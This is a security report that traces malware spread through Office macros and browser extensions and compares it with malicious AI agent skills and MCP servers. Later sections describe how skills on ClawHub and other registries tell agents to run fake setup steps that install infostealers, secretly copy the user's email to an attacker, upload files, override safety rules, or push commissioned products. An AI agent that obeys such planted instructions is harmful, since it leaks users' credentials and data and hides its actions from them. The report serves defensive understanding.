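# Lessons from Office macro and browser extension malware for AI agent tool marketplaces

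## What macros, browser extensions and agent tools have in common

Office macros, browser extensions and AI agent tools are add-ons that give a host program, such as Word, Chrome or an AI agent, functions its makers did not build in. People often use add-ons written by strangers. Once an add-on runs, it has some or all of the user's authority over files, accounts and web pages, which makes it useful to the user and attractive to criminals.

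Attackers have spread malware through macros and browser extensions for years. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as running commands or editing files, are a newer target. An agent tool is any installable addition to an AI agent, including skills, plugins and MCP servers. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a post by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reports that hundreds of tools for the popular agent OpenClaw were malicious by early February 2026.

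### Office macros

A macro is a small program that sits inside an Office document. Its author usually writes it in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), the programming language of Word, Excel and the other Office programs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Microsoft Office macro security* explains that users can also make one without writing code, by recording a series of commands for Office to replay later. Microsoft's VBA reference gives a harmless example of a macro that shows a message when someone first saves a new document, asking them to put it on a certain network drive.

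A macro can run without the user starting it. Excel, for example, can run one whenever a workbook opens, and Microsoft's *Automatically run a macro when opening a workbook* explains how to set this up. A macro can do nearly everything that a person can do in Office with a mouse, a keyboard or a dialog box. It can also pass commands to the operating system and download data from the internet, so it can read, change or send most of what the user could. *Analysis and Correlation of Visual Evidence in Campaigns of Malicious Office Documents* (2021) reports that, because of these abilities, malicious documents often serve as "droppers", files that fetch the actual malware from elsewhere.

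Office now runs macros automatically only if the user or an administrator has marked the file, its location or its publisher as trusted. Since 2022, Office on Windows has also blocked macros by default in files from the internet, as Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains.

### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a third-party program that adds functions to a browser and can often read or change the pages a user visits. Popular ones block advertisements, check grammar or translate text. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) reports almost 125,000 Chrome extensions, with more than 1.6 billion active users between them.

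Three parts of an extension matter for security:

- The **manifest** is a file in which the extension declares its parts and the permissions it requests. It is the only file that every extension must have, according to Mozilla's *Anatomy of an extension*.
- The **background script** responds to events in the browser, whether or not any particular page is open. In current Chrome extensions it takes the form of a "service worker", which the browser loads when an event calls for it.
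- A **content script** runs inside web pages. It can read a page, alter it and pass information back to the rest of the extension.

A small demonstration in Google's *Content scripts* has all three. The manifest requests permission to run scripts in the tab the user is viewing. When the user clicks the extension's button, the background script injects a one-line content script that turns the page orange. Other extensions need no click, because the manifest can list websites on which a content script runs automatically.

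The content script works in the page as the user sees it. If the user is logged in to webmail and the extension has access to that site, the script can read the messages on the screen and pass them to the background script, which can send them elsewhere. The content script can read the page's content even though Chrome runs it in what Google calls an "isolated world", which keeps the script's variables from clashing with the page's.

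Most people get extensions from a marketplace, a public catalogue from which users or agents install add-ons written by third parties. One example is the Chrome Web Store. Google is its platform vendor, the organisation that controls the host program or its marketplace and can change their defaults. Google's engineers vet extensions before publication, but Hsu and colleagues note that malicious ones still get through. Some extensions reach the browser by sideloading, which is installation by a route other than the user's own choice in the official store. For example, another program on the computer may install one.

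### Agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to learn a task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the published description of the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a short description followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The skill's author may add separate folders for scripts, reference documents, and templates or other resources. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses the example of a skill for PDF files. Claude, Anthropic's model, already understood PDFs but could do little to change them, and the skill enables it to fill out a form.

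The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). When the user asks for something that matches a description, such as filling in a form, the agent loads all of SKILL.md and follows it, opening reference files and running scripts only as the task requires. So a skill usually starts because the agent selects it, without a click from the user at that moment. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security weaknesses in skills, points out that this gives people fewer chances to review what is about to run.

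A skill has the same authority as the agent that uses it, and that authority varies widely. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can execute commands, handle files and make network requests. VirusTotal warns that a bad skill there can damage almost the entire system unless the user has put the agent in a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach).

### MCP servers

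An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a common format for messages between agents and other software. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, uses travel planning as its example. A user asks an assistant to plan a trip abroad. The language model produces structured requests for the information it needs, and a component of the agent called the client passes them to an MCP server. The server matches each request to one of its tools, such as a flight search or a lookup of visa rules, and the results return along the same path to the user as an itinerary.

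The specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) allows a server to be either a process on the user's machine or a remote service, and the server's authority depends heavily on which it is. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* advises developers to warn users that a local server runs with the same privileges as the client. A remote server cannot open the user's files directly. It receives what the agent sends and can act on any account the user has given it access to. That access may be broad. The NSA describes how users of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave its tools blanket permission to act for them, so the tools could read and write in both private and public projects.

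### The shared structure

Excel can run code when a workbook opens, Chrome injects extensions' content scripts into web pages, and AI agents follow the skills they load. These are all intended features, so an attacker only has to get someone to agree to install or run a malicious add-on, and doesn't need a flaw in the host program.

Attackers usually get the user's agreement through social engineering, which means deceiving a person into taking the step that an attack needs. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) cites Microsoft reports that attackers were moving from exploits, which depend on software flaws, towards macros. Office had by then disabled macros by default, but attackers tricked victims into granting permission. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) has a similar threat model for skills, in which an attacker publishes a malicious skill in an open marketplace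 and an agent later runs it on the user's behalf.

Flaws do occur in this kind of software. The NSA lists one in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run their own code. The developers fixed it in a new version. There is no equivalent fix for a macro that does only what macros can do. The platform vendor, or the organisation that uses the software, has to restrict the feature itself, which also inconveniences honest users. When the Australian Cyber Security Centre compared approaches to macro security, it rated disabling all macros "very high" for security benefit and "high" for the friction it causes in a business. Letting users decide case by case, with no other safeguards, scored low on both. The Centre explains that users can't be expected to make the right security decision every time.

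A user's approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because it tends to stay in effect after what the user reviewed has changed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the trust model of skills as a single approval that persists. Similarly, according to the NSA, an approved MCP server can often change its capabilities or the data it accesses without new approval.

### Where the add-ons differ

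The four types differ in how they reach the user and in how much they can touch afterwards.

| | Office macro | Browser extension | Agent skill | MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How it arrives** | Inside a document, often an email attachment or a download | From a store, sometimes by sideloading | From a marketplace, a code repository or a local folder | As a program to run locally, or as a connection to a remote service |
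| **Who controls the route** | No single organisation | The platform vendor, for its own store | The marketplace's operator, if the skill comes from one | The server's publisher, sometimes with a registry in between |
| **Does it update itself?** | No, a new version normally means a new file | Yes, through the browser | Depends on the agent and the marketplace | A remote server can change at any time; a local one depends on its setup |
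| **Is it confined?** | No, it can run system commands | Largely to the browser, within its permissions | Only as far as the agent is | A local server is not, unless someone sandboxes it; a remote one has the access the user gave it |

Skills now have their own public registries, where anyone can browse and install third-party work. *MalSkills* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, names ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsMP. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the way skills are distributed as structurally similar to that of browser extensions, and warns that an update can silently modify a skill after installation. But an extension works inside a browser, whereas a skill can reach "system-level execution" (*Agent Skills in the Wild*). A skill is therefore distributed like a browser extension and, on an agent without a sandbox, has the reach of a macro. This is the main reason to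 expect that defences that worked only for macros or only for extensions will not be enough for skills.

### Why the text of a skill matters as much as its scripts

The scripts in a skill are ordinary code, and a scanner can examine them much as it would examine a macro. SKILL.md is prose, but the agent acts on it, so it can have the same effect as code. For example, a skill for writing reports could include an instruction to send a copy of every finished report to an outside address. An agent with access to the user's email could do this without a script in the skill.

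*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, reports that 84.2% of the vulnerabilities it identified were in natural-language documentation. This figure does not measure how common malicious skills are. The study contrasts this with npm and PyPI, the main public catalogues of JavaScript and Python packages, where installers do not treat a package's documentation as instructions. It also notes that an attack through a skill can be written entirely in ordinary sentences, whereas an attack on a browser requires some programming.

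Prose instructions are also harder to check than code. A scanner can search VBA code for the command that starts another program, but a writer can phrase the same request to an agent in many ways, and what the agent then does depends on the model and the task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* concludes that static analysis, which examines code without running it, cannot capture everything a skill might do. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view by comparing a skill with a single function, such as a web search. A developer can verify the function's schema, a fixed description of its inputs and outputs, before using it, but can only partly verify a skill in this way.

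Attackers may also write the text for the human reader. VirusTotal found skills with "setup" instructions for users to download and run a program from an outside source. The skill itself could contain almost no code, and in one such case no antivirus engine flagged the skill.

These problems are closely related to prompt injection, an attack in which a language model reads text containing an attacker's instructions and follows them as if they came from the user or the developer. The attack is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between the two. The attacker's text can be in a web page, an email or the description of a tool on an MCP server. It can also come from another agent. The NSA warns that one agent may treat another's output as a command when it should treat it as passive content.

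In most of these cases the principle for defence is clear, even if it is hard to enforce. The agent should treat the web page or email as data and not follow instructions in it. This principle does not work for a skill, because the purpose of a skill is to give the agent instructions. *Securing the AI Agent* observes that the model interprets SKILL.md as trusted context. An agent that refused all instructions from strangers would be safe from their malicious skills, but it also could not use their harmless ones, such as a skill for working with PDFs.

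## How macro malware and malicious extensions spread

Macro malware spreads inside documents. At first people shared infected files with each other, and later attackers emailed them in bulk. Malicious extensions reach browsers through the official store, through other malware on the computer, or as an update to an extension already in use. Attackers gave up some of these methods within a few years and have used others for more than a decade, largely depending on how much money each method made.

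### Concept and self-copying documents

Until the mid-1990s, most people believed that a computer could catch a virus only by running a program. In 1994 the researcher Joel McNamara wrote a macro virus that disproved this, but he kept it secret, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022), a security company's account of macro malware. In 1995 an unknown author released another, Concept, which spread around the world.

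A Word macro virus such as Concept is a macro in a document. When someone opens the document, the macro copies itself into the template that Word uses for other documents, so the documents that person writes afterward carry the virus too. Anyone who opens one of them starts the cycle again. The virus's author has nothing more to do, because people exchange documents anyway. Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware* reports that Microsoft accidentally helped distribute Concept on some of the CDs it released for Windows 95. By late 1997 Concept reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections.

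Concept did its victims almost no harm. It displayed a box with the number 1 and an OK button, and its code contained a remark that this was enough to prove the author's point. The author made no money from it.

### Melissa and mass mailing

Concept could spread only when someone happened to share a file. Melissa, which David L. Smith released in March 1999, emailed itself. Smith posted it to a newsgroup (an early kind of internet forum) about sex, in a document that supposedly listed logins for pornographic websites. On the afternoon of Friday 26 March, reports began to reach CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinated responses to security incidents. The advisory from CERT (1999) describes how the virus got from one person to the next:

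1. The victim receives an email from someone who has the victim in their address book. The subject line is "Important Message From" and the sender's name. The text says that the attached Word document is the one the victim asked for.
2. The victim opens the document in Word 97 or Word 2000. If macros are enabled, the virus runs at once.
3. The virus lowers Word's security settings, so that Word will run macros in future without a warning.
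4. It checks the Windows registry, a database of settings, for a mark that it leaves on each computer. If it finds the mark, it sends no email.
5. If there is no mark, it uses Microsoft's Outlook program to send the same kind of message, with an infected document attached, to the first 50 entries in every address book that the user can read.
6. It leaves its mark and copies itself into Word's standard template, so that new documents will carry it.

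If all 50 recipients of one victim's messages opened the document and each had 50 new contacts, the virus would send 2,500 messages in the second round and 125,000 in the third. Real address books overlap and many people would not have opened the file, but some entries were mailing lists, which passed the message to all their members. Many large organisations told CERT that their mail servers had slowed down. The Los Angeles Times (1999) named Microsoft among the companies hit, although a spokesman said that the company had limited its email traffic and lost no confidential information. Other victims could have leaked confidential information, because the virus sometimes attached one of their own documents in place of the original.

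Melissa needed a person to open the document, and CERT found no sign that it used a new software flaw. Its main advantage was that the request to open the document came from someone the person knew, usually another victim who didn't know the email had gone out.

Trend Micro puts the damage at "no less than" $80 million, while Check Point Research cites $1.1 billion. Smith did not profit from the damage and was sentenced to 20 months in federal prison.

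Macro malware then declined. Check Point Research attributes this to computer crime becoming a business, since a VBA macro could not record keystrokes or intercept web traffic and so was of little use to a thief. Trend Micro gives more credit to defenders, who were dealing with a technique that had hardly changed. It also recorded a brief return in 2006, with nearly 19,000 detections in April and 22,000 in September, which it linked to the times of year when companies use Office most for taxes and budgets. These explanations are compatible, but neither source tests them.

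### Documents that ask the reader to enable content

Macro malware came back in the 2010s because criminals found a way to make money from it. The document could serve as a dropper for a more capable program, so the macro did not have to steal anything itself. Documents were also a good disguise, because most users had by then learned not to run programs that arrived by email.

The remaining obstacle was that Office disabled macros in such documents until the user enabled them. Some attackers got around this by exploiting software flaws, but many victims had already installed the fixes for publicly known flaws, and a secret flaw cost more than an ordinary criminal campaign could earn. It was cheaper to ask the user to enable the macros. A typical email claimed to contain an invoice or a court summons. The document opened on an image, often made to look like a message from Office, that told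 the user to click the button to see the contents. Check Point Research jokingly calls users' willingness to comply "CVE-0", after the numbering system for software flaws, because no vendor can patch it.

Tens of thousands of people clicked to enable macros in malicious Office documents. Check Point Research began collecting these documents automatically in 2015 and eventually found hundreds of thousands. Most of them downloaded Emotet, a program that at first stole banking details and whose operators later sold other criminals access to infected computers. Many of the documents had no detections on VirusTotal when the researchers found them. Attackers also slightly altered the images that asked readers to enable macros, so that text-recognition software would misread the request but people could still read it easily.

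Attackers made money from these documents by using them to install malware that stole data or targeted banks and their customers. Trend Micro lists ZeuS, an infostealer (malware that collects passwords, session cookies, keys and wallet data), which spread through Word files in April 2014. Dridex, which targeted customers of European banks, followed in November. Vawtrak, which targeted large banks such as Citibank and HSBC, began using macros in February 2015.

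Even criminals with little skill could profit from macro malware. Check Point Research mentions Dton, a Nigerian spammer who earned a great deal by sending basic macro malware and resented paying for his tools. The method suited people like him because it needed only an email and a convincing picture. It remained common until 2022, when Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet.

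### Sideloading by other malware

An extension does not travel inside a document, so attackers needed other ways to deliver it. One was sideloading, in which a program already on the computer installed the extension. The user might have installed that program for another purpose and never seen the extension's store page.

With this method, the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to choose the extension and can install it on every computer the first program reaches. But the attacker must first get that program onto those computers, or pay someone who can.

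An extension can be useful even to an attacker who already has a program on the computer, because it works inside pages where the user is logged in and sees which sites the user visits. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015), a study by Google staff, found that criminals used malicious extensions mainly to make money from web traffic and from tracking users, whereas operators of ordinary malware relied more on spam and bank theft.

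Attackers still use this method, and their aims have widened. *Sneaky malware can force rogue extensions onto Chrome and Edge* (Cubbins, 2026) describes an operation that installs extensions without the user's consent to steal passwords and online banking details. *Chrome and Edge browsers hijacked by KREMLIN malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that malware is taking over the same two browsers to steal credentials and session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in.

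### Store listings promoted by deception

Attackers can also publish an extension in the official store and persuade people to install it. The listing alone may attract no users, so attackers often advertise it elsewhere under a false identity.

DomainTools' *Hidden Threats of Dual-Function Malware Found in Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes an unknown attacker who had been building websites to spread malicious Chrome extensions since about February 2024. The sites imitated banks, VPN services, productivity tools and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and each sent visitors to a matching extension in the Chrome Web Store. Most of the extensions did what they promised, so users had no obvious reason to remove them, but the extensions also sent data to the attacker's servers and could run any code the servers sent back.

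Attackers also use paid advertising to spread malicious extensions. In January 2026, researchers documented NexShield, an extension that impersonated the ad blocker uBlock Origin Lite. According to the security company Arete, malicious advertisements led people to NexShield's page in the official store. Installing extensions only from the official store would not have protected users from it.

Malicious extensions now often pose as AI products. Microsoft (2026) analysed one that used the name of Perplexity, an AI search service, and sent everything the user typed into the browser's search bar through an unrelated server. Citing earlier research, Microsoft says attackers choose this disguise because people associate AI tools with productivity and legitimacy, are installing many of them, and are less suspicious of AI assistants built into the browser.

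Search companies share advertising revenue with partners that send them traffic, so an extension that quietly routes searches through such a partner earns money whenever its users search. SecuriTricks' *How 23 Browser Extensions Silently Monetize ~758,000 Users' Searches* (2026) describes one such campaign, SearchJack, whose extensions posed as maps, satellite viewers and news readers. They sent searches through at least eight intermediaries, mostly to a Yahoo partner programme. Ofonagoro's *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (2026) describes a larger group, which came to light in October, and puts its total at 13.4 million installations.

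Malicious extensions also target browsing data. SecurityWeek's *Over 300 Malicious Chrome Extensions Caught Leaking or Stealing User Data* reports that 287 extensions were sending out users' browsing histories or search results. Jagpal and colleagues described much the same business a decade earlier. Each user's data is probably worth little, so the method favours attackers who can reach very many people and stay unnoticed.

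### Why a few extensions did most of the harm

Over three years, Jagpal and colleagues identified 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of everything developers submitted to the Chrome Web Store. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Yet fewer than 100, roughly 1% of the total, escaped immediate detection and infected more than 50 million people.

The number of users a malicious extension reaches depends largely on how long it stays available. Extensions gain users gradually, so one that Google removes in the first hour has few or none. If nobody notices the malware, the extension can keep gaining users until somebody looks at it again.

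A high detection rate can give a misleading impression of safety. Google's system caught 96.5% of malicious extensions, but an extension with no users counts as much toward that figure as one with a million. If attackers submit 1,000 malicious extensions to a store and it stops 965 before anyone installs them, all the victims come from the other 35, and a single popular extension may account for most of the victims.

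The same arithmetic explains why attackers kept submitting extensions that mostly failed. An attempt costs little, and one success can pay for many failures.

### Takeover of a trusted extension

An attacker who takes over an established extension immediately gains access to its users. Browsers install updates automatically, so people who installed a legitimate extension years ago can receive a malicious version without doing anything, and their original approval still applies to it.

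In an early case from 2017, spammers apparently got into the account of Chris Pederick, the developer of the Web Developer extension. Alta Densidad's *[Alerta] Hackean extensión de Chrome con más de 1 millón de usuarios* (2017) reports that he had to urge everyone to install a corrected version.

On 24 December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a company that sells software to prevent data leaks, received a deceptive email at an address the company published for support requests. According to Cyberhaven (2024), the link in the email led to a genuine Google page that asked for permission on behalf of an application named "Privacy Policy Extension". The employee agreed, and this one approval was enough for the attacker to publish new versions of the company's extension. WinCert's *Cyberhaven Chrome extension breached* states that the employee gave away login credentials, but Cyberhaven denies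 this. The employee's account had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but this did not stop the attack because the attacker never had to log in.

The attacker added malicious code to a clean copy of the extension, and this version passed the store's review. It was active for about 25 hours from the early morning of 25 December (UTC), and Cyberhaven's security team noticed it only after 22 hours. Koi Security writes that the update reached nearly all of the extension's 400,000 users, whereas Cyberhaven mentions only a portion of its customers. The code looked for users logged in to Facebook and collected their access tokens, cookies and advertising account details. Someone who controls such an account can buy advertisements at the owner's expense.

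Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites an investigation by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which identified more than 30 other extensions that the campaign against Cyberhaven may have compromised. Together they had over 2.6 million users.

A year later, an attacker compromised Trust Wallet's browser extension, which stores cryptocurrency, without having to deceive an employee. In November 2025 a wider attack on npm packages had exposed the key that the company used to upload new versions to the Chrome Web Store. Trust Wallet believes that the attacker used this key to submit a malicious version, which the store reviewed and then released automatically on 24 December. That version did not go through the company's own approval process. By 26 December the attacker had emptied 2,520 wallets of about $8.5 million, an average of about $3,400 each.

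Attackers can also buy an existing extension. LayerX, a browser security company, examined a group of extensions that turned harmful shortly after the store listed a new owner. QuickLens, a tool for searching with images, did this in February 2026. TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* notes that QuickLens had carried the store's "Featured" badge. "Save image as Type", which changed hands in November 2025, had also carried the badge. A column on longform.social says this extension replaced the codes that shops use to credit websites for referring buyers, so that the commission went to the extension's owner.

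Some attackers build an extension themselves and wait until users trust it before adding malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes a group that ran five extensions legitimately from 2018 until mid-2024, when an update made them download and run new code every hour. The operators of a campaign named Superior created 14 extensions, added malware once these had gained users' trust, and acquired five more from legitimate developers, according to CyberInsider. Zanki (2026), in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, identified code for emptying cryptocurrency wallets among the campaign's malware.

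The table gives the reach of the main cases. Smith cautions in *Superior* that such user counts show how many people an update could have reached, and that the number it harmed may be much smaller.

| Extension | How the attacker got control | Malicious update | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Developer | Apparent hijacking of the developer's account | By 3 August 2017 | Over 1 million | Alta Densidad |
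| Clean Master and four others | The attackers ran them honestly for years | Mid-2024 | 300,000 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Cyberhaven | Permission from a deceived employee | 25 December 2024 | Up to 400,000 | Koi Security |
| Trust Wallet | A leaked upload key | 24 December 2025 | 2,520 wallets emptied | Trust Wallet |
| Save image as Type | Change of owner | Date uncertain | Over 1 million | longform.social |
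| QuickLens | Change of owner | 17 February 2026 | About 7,000 | TechRepublic |
| Enable Right Click & Copy | Acquisition from its developer | By August 2026 | About 70,000 on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge | CyberInsider |

Researchers happened to find these individual cases, so we can't tell from them how common takeovers are. But the method worked on extensions with very different numbers of users. Commissions and search traffic bring in little money per user, so an extension with a million users is the natural target. A cryptocurrency wallet can be worth thousands of dollars, so even QuickLens, with 7,000 users, was worth taking over.

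## How malicious tools reach AI agents

Attackers have reached many AI agents through skills, using methods they had already tried on browser extensions. They publish skills under false pretences, copy popular ones, or add malware to a skill after it has gained users. But both the user and the agent read a skill, so an attacker can try to deceive either.

### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an AI agent that people connect to email, calendars, WhatsApp and other accounts. It quickly became popular. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of its skills, mentions more than 141,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects to show interest. Users extend OpenClaw with skills from its marketplace, ClawHub. In early 2026 ClawHub did not review skills for security before publishing them, according to OpenSourceMalware.

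Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, had an OpenClaw agent that regularly installed new skills from ClawHub. He and the agent checked all 2,857 skills then available. Koi (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of them appeared to come from one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The agent narrates Koi's post, but Yomtov confirmed every finding.

The ClawHavoc skills had useful-sounding names and professional documentation. A "Prerequisites" section explained how to get another program that the skill supposedly needed, which was the malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows it was a trojan that could record keystrokes.

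The false prerequisite, like the image in a Word document with instructions to enable macros, made the attacker's step look like a routine part of getting something to work. Security researchers call this kind of false prerequisite ClickFix, a method attackers also adopted as a successor to macros.

The agent can make the deception more convincing. Meller (2026), in *From magic to malware*, points out that an agent with permission to run commands may carry out the false setup step itself. An agent without that permission can still describe the step as the standard way to install the skill, so the user hears the attacker's request from an assistant they trust. Trend Micro found that attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub and SkillsMP, and describes a shift from deceiving people to manipulating their agents. The attackers still needed the user to enter a password in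 a box the malware displayed.

### Who was at risk

Cryptocurrency users were the most obvious targets. Koi counted 111 skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers, and Atomic Stealer can take data from more than 60 kinds of wallet. Another 57 skills posed as YouTube utilities. The attackers also gave 29 skills names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

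Programmers were valuable targets too, because people who install agent skills are likely to have many passwords and keys for servers and cloud accounts, some of which may belong to an employer. Meller, writing for the password manager 1Password, found that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time, a Twitter tool, listed a fake prerequisite that led to an infostealer. Its high download count, which users often treat as a sign of legitimacy, did not mean it was safe.

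ClawHavoc continued after Koi exposed it. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, including fake security scanners. ClawHub added automated scanning, but between February and May Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the scanning had not blocked. One account published two of them on 17 May, with the same kind of false prerequisite and a new server. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

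### A study of 98,380 skills

The researchers behind *Do Not Mention This to the User*, which appeared in February 2026, examined a much larger sample. In January they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which mainly index skills that programmers keep on GitHub. They looked for malicious ones in three steps:

1. They searched every skill for suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and used a language model to help assess the written instructions. This left 4,287 skills.
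2. They ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake credentials and recorded what it did. They saw suspicious behaviour in 762, such as connections to addresses that the documentation did not mention.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original sample.

The study describes its count of 157 malicious skills as a lower bound. Each test ended after 60 seconds, and the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They examined 413 of the 4,130 skills they had flagged but not confirmed as malicious, and 93.2% of these contained triggers that had not gone off during the test. If that share held for all 4,130, and every such skill were malicious, the total would be about 4% of the sample. Some of the triggers may be harmless, so the true rate is uncertain, but the confirmed rate of 0.16% is probably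 too low.

The study identifies two kinds of attacker. "Data Thieves," who accounted for 110 of the 157 skills, get the user's computer to download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials. "Agent Hijackers," who accounted for 16, write instructions that override the agent's safety rules or the user's wishes. Eight skills combined the two methods, and the other 23 used neither.

One actor was responsible for 85 of the skills (54.1%). The actor used one template to imitate brands in 15 industries, including finance and healthcare. Every copy installed code from an outside server and included an assurance that it never transmitted users' credentials.

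The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. By then some had been available for up to three months, with no way for users to tell them from harmless ones.

### Scripts, instructions and listings

An attacker can put the malicious part of a skill in a script, in the instructions to the agent, or in the listing that leads an agent to choose the skill.

A skill called math-calculator contained a **malicious script**. The skill's description offered ordinary arithmetic, but one line of the script gave an attacker control of the user's computer. Anyone who opened the script could have found the line, but the skill's name and description gave no reason to look. Another skill in the same study copied a legitimate tool for PowerPoint files. The attacker had added three lines to its 484 lines of instructions, telling the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded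 the user's files.

An email skill in the study included instructions for the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of messages, without asking the user's permission or mentioning it in conversation.

Attackers also use instructions to influence the agent's advice. Unit 42 describes money-radar, a skill that offered to compare banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the products without updating the skill. Malicious browser extensions had taken commissions on links that users were going to click anyway, but money-radar made the agent recommend the products itself.

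**Listing text** can influence which skill an agent chooses. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested this with 100 real skills from ClawHub. They made copies of each skill that worked identically and added one sentence to each copy's description. Each added sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, urged the agent to use it, said that its developers actively maintained it, or called it trustworthy. The researchers then gave an agent a task and a choice between the original and a copy, in 2,000 trials for each of four language models. On average, the agents chose the reworded copy 77.6% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had no preference.

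Before an agent can choose a skill, the marketplace's search has to return it. Many registries convert the user's query and each skill's text into lists of numbers, then rank the skills by how similar their lists are to the query's. Saha and colleagues raised a skill's score by adding a short string of words to its text. In one test, the altered skills reached the top ten of their category 80% of the time, but each competed with only 20 others, so it would have reached the top ten about half the time by chance.

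A more realistic test used a formula like ClawHub's, which also rewards downloads. Altered skills with an average number of downloads beat the originals in 74% of cases. New skills with no downloads won in 94% of cases at launch, but only 40% an hour later. Popularity therefore gives established skills some protection, although an attacker may be able to fake popularity.

The researchers ran these experiments without uploading their malicious skills to a public marketplace. One of the 157 skills in the larger study, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, may be a real attempt to make an agent use a particular skill. It posed as a safety tool and contained a "mandatory activation protocol".

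### Why estimates of prevalence differ

Estimates of how many skills are malicious range from under 0.2% to 17%, and some figures for unsafe skills are higher still.

| Source | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills on skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
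| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills on ClawHub | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
| Koi, updated count | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Malicious skills | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Koi, first count | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub, early 2026 | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk (2026) | Skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, February 2026 | Critical security flaws | 13% |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first few weeks | Malicious payloads | About 17% |

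Some of the difference comes from definitions. Snyk's 13% covers critical security flaws, which an honest developer can introduce by mistake. *Agent Skills in the Wild* similarly found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of the skills it analysed. Saha and colleagues cite reports of up to 47% for ClawHub, but that figure combines malicious behaviour with other security issues. None of these three percentages measures how many developers meant to do harm.

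Even audits that looked for malicious skills on the same marketplace disagreed. Koi and *ClawdPwned* examined ClawHub when it was about the same size, but Koi found malicious skills at six times the rate. The researchers may have used different standards, or many ClawHavoc skills may have arrived between the two audits.

The timing of a count matters because marketplaces grow quickly. Koi found more than twice as many malicious skills in its second count, but the rate fell from 11.9% to 7.7% because ClawHub had nearly quadrupled in size.

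A single active attacker can also account for much of the measured rate. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's first count would have been six skills, or about 0.2% of ClawHub. This is close to the rate in the 98,380-skill study, which would fall to 0.07% without its most active attacker. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore depend on whether the sample included a large campaign. Uploading another copy of a skill takes an attacker very little effort, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

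These rates also do not give the chance that a particular user will install malware, because some skills are far more popular than others. A marketplace with one malicious skill in a thousand could still be dangerous if that skill were its most downloaded, as the fake Twitter tool was on ClawHub.

### Skills that became malicious later

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, a registry that the cloud company Vercel runs. The attacker built up an audience with harmless skills before adding malware, much as some developers of malicious browser extensions had done.

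On 2 July the attacker created an imitation of the organisation behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied its code and skills. The copied skills were on skills.sh by 5 July, still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions, and the leading skill reached eighth place on the site's trending list that day. Zenity noticed the campaign on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

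The attacker put the malicious command in a secondary file, which the agent would open only if it needed to install Paperclip. Someone who checked only the main file would have seen descriptions of ordinary tasks. An agent that followed the setup instructions ran an infostealer, which searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and cloud credentials.

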